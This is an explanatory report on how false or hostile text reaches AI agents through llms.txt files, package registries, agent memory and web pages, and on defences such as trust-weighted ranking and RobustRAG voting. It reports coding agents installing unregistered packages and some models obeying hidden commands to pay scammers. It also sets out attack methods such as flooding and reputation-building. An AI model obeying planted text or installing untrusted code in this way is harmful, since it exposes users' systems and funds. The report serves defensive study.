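An llms.txt file is a guide to a website, written for language models. The format proposed in PyPI's *llms txt* includes brief background, guidance and links to more detailed pages. Software companies often add installation commands to theirs.

An Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. It found 8,265 of these files, according to Schneier (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. In that count, 120 files, each on a different site, named at least one software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the start-up as Pandex and puts the number of files at 8,565. Such a name can get into a file in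 many innocent ways. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that a model had made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the free names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server. A few dozen more responses followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

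Somebody else had already used the method with real malware. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) describes a file published by Clerk, which sells login software. The file contained what looked like a normal installation command, but the package registry npm had no package of that name until a stranger registered it and uploaded malware. Clerk fixed the problem after the researchers warned it. It said that the command was safe if the agent had got the program from Clerk's own plugin, but that it could otherwise have installed the malware.

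The attacker changed what a name in Clerk's file referred to, without altering the file itself. A signature on the file would still have been valid, its hash would have matched, and its site would have been on a list of approved vendor sites. These controls would help against someone who edited the file, but few publishers have even these. webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 hosting companies with an llms.txt file and reported that none had any control that would detect a change to it.

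A check on the package itself would have been more useful. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents install from untrusted registries almost unconditionally, though the same models detect the attack when asked to look for it. It also reports that a short security prompt and an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of this gap. The check would need to compare the package's owner with the vendor, because the attacker's package does exist and would pass a check for existence alone.

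It is unclear how often agents read these files. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97 per cent of llms.txt files were never read. According to Search Engine Journal, about 1,100 of the roughly 38,000 domains with a valid file had any traffic to it. Coding agents made 10 per cent of the requests, slightly fewer than the tools that audit or study such files.

That sample covers websites of every kind, whereas coding agents mostly need software documentation, so the average may be a poor guide to a vendor like Clerk. The responses to Pandex's server show that some agents install what they find named in documentation, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. The recorded processes identify the program that ran each installation but not the page it had read, so some agents may have found the same names elsewhere.

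### Ranking by trust

A retriever can also treat origin as a preference instead of a strict rule, ranking documents from trusted channels higher but still returning others. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an agent memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote a plausible false answer and three short conversations that repeated it. These 360 false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the collection. They contained no commands and were tuned to the retriever only by reusing the question's key words. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question from 15 retrieved memories, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

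Aegis screens the content of every new memory before storing it. In a separate test, this screening caught 83 per cent of injected commands in one collection and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5 per cent, but its detailed results give that figure for a version without the language-model classifier.) The screening blocked none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not help, because a filter that checks only the text would need the correct answer to recognise a false one.

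That left the ranking. Aegis scores each memory m against a query q roughly as follows, with some smaller terms omitted:

score(m) = wₛ × similarity(q, m) + wₜ × trust(m)

Memories from the user's own conversations get a trust score of 0.7, while those from web pages, tool results and other agents' text get 0. The default weights are 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so a trusted memory gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, equivalent to 0.175 of similarity (0.105 ÷ 0.60). The false memories were phrased like the question and scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence, so the bonus was too small to make up the difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which made the bonus equivalent to 0.544 of similarity.

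| Collection | No ranking by trust | Default weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories added, and many harmless memories also labelled untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The default weights made no significant difference to accuracy, but the changed weights helped when the untrusted material was not needed. The 70 per cent in the second row overstates the benefit, because the harmless memories that the ranking removed were irrelevant to the questions and had only been a distraction. In the last row, the true answer never reached the model for any of the 120 questions, but 96 per cent of its answers were some form of "I don't know".

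With the changed weights, false memories still made up 8.8 per cent of what the system retrieved from the first collection, while it retrieved no true answers from the last. The false memories were probably still retrieved because attackers wrote them to imitate the question, which honest authors have no reason to do. A penalty on untrusted text can therefore hurt honest authors more than attackers.

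On Tuesday morning, the false post and the analyst's test both come from the public web, so a ranking like this would treat them alike. The default weights would do little to keep the false post out, and the changed weights could let a few loosely relevant documents from the company's own files displace both.

The last collection was a deliberate worst case. Karunanidhi estimates that a system whose evidence is 10 per cent untrusted would lose about 10 per cent of its answerable questions. The results also come from one memory system and an attacker who did not try to adapt. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted channels, instead of applying a penalty, but has not built this.

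The test also assumed that the labels were correct. Karunanidhi cites Louck's (2026) argument that attackers can launder untrusted text by getting the agent to summarise it, a trusted tool to repeat it, or other sources to confirm it.

### Answering from each passage separately

The main danger for methods that rely on agreement among sources is that an attacker can arrange the agreement. The best-known of these methods is RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It is designed to withstand a limited number of poisoned passages, whatever they contain.

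An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single poisoned passage can affect how the model treats the others. In its basic form, RobustRAG calls the model once for each passage, and the model answers from that passage alone or replies that it doesn't know. RobustRAG then combines the answers so that each has limited influence.

For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For short written answers, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest without showing it the passages again. For longer texts, it adds up the probabilities that the separate calls assign to each possible next word.

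The voting version has the simplest guarantee. Let p be the number of poisoned passages. Among the genuine passages that remain, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > p

This is because p poisoned passages can add at most p votes to the runner-up. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. It protects the answer that the genuine passages support, and that answer is correct only if those passages are.

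Suppose that a few weeks after the disclosure, when more people have tested the library's default settings, an agent asks whether those settings block the attack. It retrieves ten passages. Seven correctly answer no, the fifth-ranked passage mistakenly answers yes, and the third and ninth don't address the question, so the agent ignores them. Each poisoned passage adds a yes vote and pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten.

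| Poisoned passages | Genuine votes for no | Genuine votes for yes | Genuine lead | Final vote, no to yes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7–1 | Holds |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6–2 | Holds |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6–3 | Holds |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5–4 | Holds |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4–5 | Fails |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3–6 | Fails |

The attacker wins with only four of the ten passages. Poisoned passages add votes for the false answer and often remove votes for the true one. The genuine mistake and the irrelevant passages also help the attacker.

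On Tuesday morning, only the analyst's test contradicts the false post. If the agent retrieved ten passages that included both, the vote would be tied at one each. If it retrieved five, as in the earlier example, the post would have pushed the test out of the results and would win with no opposing vote. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that a reliable answer is possible only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Park and colleagues' multi-source retrieval failed under an information monopoly for the same reason.

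Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search per question, one of them poisoned. They could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short written answers. The guarantee covers every possible attack, so results against actual attacks were better. Injected commands succeeded on up to 97 per cent of the short-answer questions without RobustRAG and on no more than 15 per cent with it. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

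The defence usually lowered accuracy only slightly on short questions, though it made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. A bigger problem for agents is that there may be no single passage that contains the whole answer. An advisory might list the vulnerable versions while a separate guide explains which settings expose them, and a model that reads each document alone cannot connect the two. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work. The models they used, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also old.

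### Newer ways of measuring agreement

*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups from the retrieved passages and combines their numerical representations instead of counting answers. For commercial models that accept only text, a separate model turns the combined representation back into words. The paper's default test uses eight passages and poisons 20 per cent of them, rounded down to one. A provable defence can therefore perform well in such a test without having to handle several poisoned passages that support each other.

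Some newer defences also judge the documents. TrustRAG, for example, scores each document by how well it agrees with others, according to *Cordon-MAS* (2026). *Cordon-MAS* describes this kind of detection as fragile because attackers can adapt their documents to evade it. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes a related objection to filters that rely on the surface of a text, which the attacker fully controls. It offers another form of consensus with a provable guarantee.

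*Socrates-RAG* (2026) points out that ReliabilityRAG, a defence designed for web search, assumes a document's search rank, or an explicit reliability score, carries information about the source's quality. These signals would help if the search engine had already identified good publishers. Xiang and colleagues did not make this assumption because attackers can manipulate rankings and dates.

*Socrates-RAG* examines how claims and sources relate to each other, looking for evidence that several documents were coordinated. It also argues that researchers should measure how many questions a system answers as well as how reliable those answers are, because a defence could otherwise score very well by refusing almost everything. It does not claim to outperform the earlier defences. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) treats agreement itself as a warning sign and uses the geometry of the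 documents' vectors to detect coordinated poisoning.

### Copies are not independent witnesses

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a claim about the library is equally likely to be true or false before the agent reads anything, and an honest author who investigates such claims is right 80 per cent of the time. After the agent reads one such author who supports the claim, it is 80 per cent likely to be true.

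Now suppose three authors investigate separately and all support the claim. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the claim is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false. The odds are therefore 64 to 1 in favour of the claim, which makes it 98.5 per cent likely to be true. If two of the authors had merely copied the third, it would still be only 80 per cent likely.

An agent usually cannot tell which of these situations it is in. The table shows how much a small doubt about this matters. In the third column, there is a 10 per cent chance that all the pages copy one honest author, and in the last, a 10 per cent chance that an attacker wrote them all and would have made the claim whether or not it was true.

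| Pages that support the claim | All independent | 10% chance of copying | 10% chance of one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 95% | 84% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 66% |

If either doubt applies, ten pages that all agree are weaker evidence than three that do. Ten independent authors who are each right 80 per cent of the time would all reach the right answer only 11 per cent of the time, so perfect agreement makes a common source more likely. This effect is much weaker for easy questions, which almost any honest author would get right. But questions about a new flaw are rarely easy, and some disagreement among early analysts is normal.

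Text on separate websites often comes from the same source. Common Crawl, which collects copies of web pages for research, grouped llms.txt files by the wording they share. Two templates, both from the website builder Wix, account for 30.5 per cent of the files, and 118,002 files use the more common one. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* reports that 68 per cent of the files come from a plugin or template. If a false sentence were added to one of these templates, an agent could find it on tens of thousands of sites whose owners had never read it.

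Copying also happens without a template. Journalists repeat a press release, and bloggers summarise the first analysis they find. RobustRAG would count the false post and the Tuesday agent's report based on it as two votes, because it processes each passage separately and doesn't check whether they share an origin.

### Flooding, imitated authority and reputation

Flooding exploits this gap. In the voting example, four posts were enough to defeat the guarantee, and a language model can write that many in seconds. One automated pass produced Karunanidhi's 360 false memories. The company also doesn't know how many of its ten passages are poisoned, so it can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular answer.

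Signatures don't prevent flooding either, because one person can create any number of keys and validly sign each post with a different one. A limit on posts per publisher works only if new identities are hard to get, for example because a registry verifies each contributor or ignores recent accounts.

Attackers can also fake agreement within a single document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which one text explains why an older answer no longer applies and cites several supposedly independent authorities for the new one. It also describes AuthChain, an earlier attack that builds a chain of evidence and adds signs of authority. Citation chains were the most successful technique in Chen and colleagues' tests.

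RobustRAG defends better against this attack than against flooding. A text that names five authorities still gets only one vote if the model reads it alone, although an attacker could get more votes by spreading the chain across several pages. Checking origin also helps, provided the agent goes to the named authorities and looks for their statements.

Attackers are harder to spot at a respected address than at an imitation of one. According to Tom's Hardware, the unclaimed names in Pandex's study included expired web domains and abandoned subdomains on hosting services. Anyone who claimed one would get a link from the vendor's own documentation without having to build a reputation like the vendor's.

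A patient attacker could earn a reputation instead. Suppose an author publishes 50 accurate write-ups under one key and then a false one. If the author's errors were random, a simple statistical estimate after the first 50 would put the chance that the next was accurate at about 98 per cent (51 ÷ 52). But an attacker chooses when to lie, and will do so when a false claim is most valuable. The false write-up has a valid signature and follows a real record of accuracy, so the agent has more reason to believe it than one from a new author.

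RobustRAG would still give that write-up only one vote. However, other analysts who trust the author may repeat the claim in good faith, giving the attacker more votes from honest people with separate accounts and long records. None of the experiments described here tested an attacker who had built up trust first, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### What the two methods can still do

A reputation takes time to build, and an attacker who signs a false write-up risks losing it. If the company discovers the falsehood on Thursday, it can stop accepting documents signed with that key and search for everything it has already retrieved from the same author. This works even if the key doesn't lead to a real person, because the key connects the documents. The company could not do this with 51 anonymous posts. A vendor whose signed advisory turns out to be wrong can also sign a correction, which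 agents can distinguish from a stranger's.

Separate answers also help with recall, because a record of RobustRAG's votes would show which passages supported each answer, whereas an ordinary log shows only what the model had in its context. When a post turns out to be false, the company could recount the votes without it and reopen only the decisions that change. That would take less work and be more precise than rerunning every task that had retrieved the post. The recount would still miss any genuine passages that the post had pushed out of the retrieved results, because the model never answered from them.

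Both methods also make attacks harder, but how much harder depends on what they count. Adding documents takes an attacker almost no effort. Adding accounts takes a little more, and using established publishers takes much more. It is harder still to fake separate evidence, such as three test results from different machines with enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

A company could use this in its rule for lowering a repair's priority. The rule might require the agent to have either a signed statement from the vendor about that exact version, or results from two organisations that had each run their own test. The false post would not qualify, even if it were copied a hundred times. The analyst's accurate test wouldn't qualify on Tuesday morning either, because nobody else would have repeated it yet, but the repair would simply keep its high priority.

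## How much deliberate poisoning has been found in use

The false post in the Tuesday example is invented, and confirmed real cases like it are hard to find. Security companies have documented attackers who wrote text to attract coding agents, businesses that planted recommendations in assistants' memories, and websites with hidden commands. In nearly all of these cases, the text contained a command or led to malicious code. Some reports show malware inside working software, while others show only an attempt.

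### PromptMink

The best-documented attack on coding agents is PromptMink, a malware campaign that the security company ReversingLabs traces to September 2025. As Pezo explains in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (2026), the attackers publish two layers of packages on the npm registry, bait and payload. The bait packages offer some cryptocurrency functions and contain no malicious code. Most of their many dependencies are popular and genuine, but a few are payload packages that steal files likely to hold passwords and keys.

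This structure helps the campaign survive removals. When npm took down one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day. They then updated the bait to use the new package, and the bait kept its name, documentation and reputation.

Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets. He points to the large number of packages and to their README files (introductory documents), in which the attackers boasted of how well each package did its job. ReversingLabs found two users of one bait package. In January 2026, Zora, a bot that had created a cryptocurrency token, wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) co-authored by Claude Opus added the package to a cryptocurrency trading agent. According to Pezo, the agent then ran the malicious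 code, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets. He does not report that anyone lost money.

Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Later versions copied whole projects and installed a key that let the attackers log in to the victim's machine. The security company Panther reported nine new packages in the first eight days of May.

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that ReversingLabs had previously linked to fake job interviews for cryptocurrency developers. Pezo cites similar control servers, the focus on cryptocurrency, months of work on a single package, and overlap with other campaigns attributed to North Korea. Panther confirms the overlap with one of those campaigns, Contagious Trader. The attribution is reasonable, but another group could copy some of these similarities.

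PromptMink is a mixed case of knowledge poisoning, because the text was a lure for a package that did the damage. The same README would have been harmless if attached to a harmless package. Much of the documentation may have been accurate, since the bait packages had real functions, and the attackers deceived by omission.

How much the text mattered is also unclear. The commit shows that Claude took part in the change, but not what it had read or whether the developer had asked for that package. Zora's comment suggests that a useful function attracted it, though it presumably learned of the function from the documentation. Pezo points out that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it, an advantage they don't have when deceiving human developers.

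### Fake exploit code on GitHub

Attackers also plant malware where a security agent would look for evidence. After a vendor discloses a flaw, researchers share proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate it. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) collected 20,423 unique GitHub repositories containing proofs of concept for flaws from 2016 to 2024. They estimated that about 2.5 per cent of the repositories were malicious, meaning they attacked whoever used them.

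El Yadmani and colleagues' tool found program files or web links in 4,839 repositories. An experienced analyst examined 312 of these and confirmed malicious indicators in 33, or about 10.5 per cent, which gives an estimate of 508 for the whole group. El Yadmani and colleagues call this a lower bound. The analyst found nothing malicious in 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3 per cent among unflagged repositories, which would add roughly 400 malicious ones.

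These counts depend heavily on the method. According to Information Security Buzz, researchers at the same institute had earlier found "symptoms of malicious intent" in 10.3 per cent of 47,313 repositories. A stricter standard probably explains part of the difference. In the newer sample, the scanning service VirusTotal flagged 101 repositories, three times as many as the analyst confirmed.

Even a strict search for malicious code can miss a well-hidden attack. YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026) describes at least seven fake exploit repositories, published from November 2025 onwards, that installed malware for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer. The attackers put the malware in a package two steps down the dependency chain, where a scan of the repository's own files would not find it. VirusTotal reported no detections for that package. The malware ran only as part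 of the fake exploit, so testing the package alone did not reveal it.

The attackers exploited the same haste as in the Tuesday example. YesWeHack, which builds scanners for new flaws, says that every hour matters after a serious flaw is disclosed. In June 2026, a stranger recommended one of the repositories to the company. Its researchers became suspicious because the account was only two weeks old and the package about a month old. An earlier fake exploit from the same campaign had already entered MDUT Extend, a community tool for testing databases, so the malware could also have reached that tool's users. The attackers targeted human researchers, but an agent that installed the exploit's dependencies and ran it would have been equally exposed. Datadog found another 49 malicious repositories in a separate campaign.

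Code that doesn't work is more common than malware. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck accepted about 45 per cent of the GitHub exploits it reviewed in 2026, down from about 51 per cent. The most common reason for rejection was a lack of exploit code, and the second most common was a fake exploit written by an AI system. Malicious code made up only a small share of what the team reviewed.

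Peterson thinks the people behind the fakes often want attention or a better CV, though he also mentions disinformation. Whatever the motive, if the Tuesday agent ran a fake exploit against the company's servers and nothing happened, it might conclude that the servers were safe. Peterson does not describe such a case, but he says many commercial security products take in GitHub exploits as signs of risk without checking them.

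Park and colleagues cite misleading exploit repositories as support for their threat model. These repositories show that strangers can publish bait where security researchers look. However, the counts cover malicious and broken code, so they are not evidence that anyone has planted false write-ups to mislead agents.

### Recommendations planted in memory

The cases that Microsoft (2026) found were much more clearly deliberate, although their aim was milder. Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or send similar links by email. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

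Microsoft identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies were all real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools can generate the buttons that carry these prompts, so a company needs little technical skill to use them.

This route bypasses search and ranking, because the user's click delivers the text straight to the assistant. The text works mainly by giving the assistant a command, but some companies also included marketing copy, which could remain in memory as a slanted description of the product. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has come to treat a site as reliable may also treat strangers' comments there as reliable.

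Microsoft used a fictional website to show how such a link can add an entry to an assistant's memory. It says the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. It doesn't identify anyone who received worse advice as a result, and its example of an executive who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

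In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that it is still mainly researchers who demonstrate it. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and spies, since Microsoft found only businesses promoting themselves. The more damaging examples, such as MINJA's swapped patient records and Forcepoint's fake travel company, remain demonstrations.

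### Sightings on the open web

Google searched for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl's archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for familiar phrases, such as ones that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They then had Gemini classify the results and reviewed them by hand. Early searches mostly found articles about prompt injection.

The genuine examples included pranks, self-promotion and requests to add context to AI summaries. One site tried to trap AI readers on a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data and some to delete a user's files, and most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The number of malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute figures, so the increase could have been small.

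Other companies found more determined attempts. Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that Forcepoint verified ten injections on live websites, with aims that included fraud and stealing access keys. Several sites shared templates, which suggests some organisation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported its first sighting of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That report dates from March 2026 and documented 22 techniques, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

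Two campaigns in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* come closer to knowledge poisoning, because they combine hidden commands with false claims. In the first, the attacker built a documentation site for a fake Python library and optimised it to rank well in searches. The site claims that developers must buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and hidden text tells agents to make the payment. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and four made the payment. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams.

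The second campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contains hidden text, aimed at agents, that labels it the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also showed them the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown only the fake. These results fit the view that poisoning works mainly where evidence is scarce. The tests show only how models behaved in Zscaler's own set-up, although Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

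The table sorts the main cases by the strength of the evidence, including some from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Case | Where it entered the chain | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in working software | PromptMink | Package registry and documentation | Malicious code, with text as the lure |
| Malware in working software | Fake exploits with hidden malware | Exploit repositories | Malicious code |
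| Real attempt, harm unknown | Malware under a package name in Clerk's llms.txt file | Genuine documentation | Malicious code |
| Real attempt, harm unknown | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Links into assistants' memories | Commands, sometimes with slanted claims |
| Real attempt, harm unknown | Fake library and fake DeBank site | Search results | Hidden commands and false claims |
| False answers in audits, intent disputed | Pravda network | Search results | False content |
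| Demonstration | Context Hub audit | Documentation service | False content and instructions |
| Demonstration | Park and colleagues' write-ups | Private copy of a corpus | False content |

### Why false claims are hard to find

Among the cases found outside the laboratory, only the Pravda network relied on false content alone. This may be partly because investigators have better ways to find other kinds of poisoning. Google searched for typical commands, Microsoft for words such as "remember", and El Yadmani and colleagues for program files and links. The false post in the Tuesday example contains none of these. Kasabji similarly notes that memory poisoning may involve no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account.

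The harm would also look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose criminals break in through the unpatched flaw two weeks after the agent lowers its priority. Investigators would find an old version of the library and a misjudged ticket. Even if they traced the ticket to the post, they would still have to work out whether its author had lied or made a mistake, and by then the author might have corrected or deleted the post.

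The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that these attacks are rare. If investigators discovered and published one in every 1,000 attacks (an invented figure), the chance of seeing no published case would be 99 per cent after ten attacks, 90 per cent after 100 and 5 per cent after about 3,000. The lack of published cases would then be evidence against thousands of attacks, but would barely help to distinguish ten from 100.

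None of this is evidence that the attacks are common. A lack of recorded attacks could mean that they went undetected or that they never happened, so anyone who claims that there are many needs some other reason to think so. One possible reason is that the attacks take little effort. But criminals who can get an agent to trust their text can often attach malware to it and steal credentials directly, whereas a false claim about a library helps them only if they later find and attack a server that an agent left exposed.

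In selling, by contrast, a false review earns money as soon as an agent recommends the product. The companies in Microsoft's study already wanted to influence recommendations, and Zendel and colleagues found that fake reviews containing no commands worked in their experiments. Product recommendations may therefore be the best place to look first for false-content attacks.

### What logging would allow a count

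To count an incident as deliberate poisoning, an investigator has to show that a claim was false, that an agent's decision depended on it, and that somebody planted it on purpose. Ordinary logs rarely contain enough evidence to show any of the three.

Microsoft has published searches that let a company count suspicious links in its email and Teams messages and see which users clicked them. These would give a reasonable count of attempts, but a click does not show what the assistant stored. To find that out, the company would need a record of each change to the assistant's memory. Kasabji recommends that every memory include its source and creation date, which would let the company match new memories to clicks.

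For documents that an agent finds by searching, a company could extend the log it would keep for recalls. It would need to add the query, the ranked results and a full copy of the text, since the page may change later. It should also record whether the agent relied on the text or rejected it, and why. It could adapt Park and colleagues' measures for this. After AI-generated material surged in 2025, VulnCheck's team began recording why it rejected each GitHub repository, which now lets it track the growth in fakes separately from malware.

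The company would then need to check a random sample of decisions, including those that seemed to go well. If it investigated only failures, it would miss false claims that had not yet caused visible trouble, and it could not estimate what share of decisions was affected. Reviewers should wait a few weeks before judging each claim, so that better evidence has time to appear.

A single company would probably learn little from this. If it checked 500 random decisions and found no poisoning, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent that assesses 200 flaws a week could make up to 62 poisoned decisions a year. Companies would have to combine their results and count the same thing. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives the number of companies in Microsoft's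 study as over 50, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts and 31 companies.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish, but patterns across repositories or posts can help. YesWeHack linked the seven repositories it examined through shared packages, matching code and commit email addresses. Datadog used one recurring contributor name and a public archive of GitHub activity to find repositories, including some that GitHub no longer hosted. For false write-ups, investigators could look for several new accounts making the same unusual claim soon after a disclosure. A single false post from an otherwise normal account would remain ambiguous, so a count should include a separate category for false claims of unknown intent.
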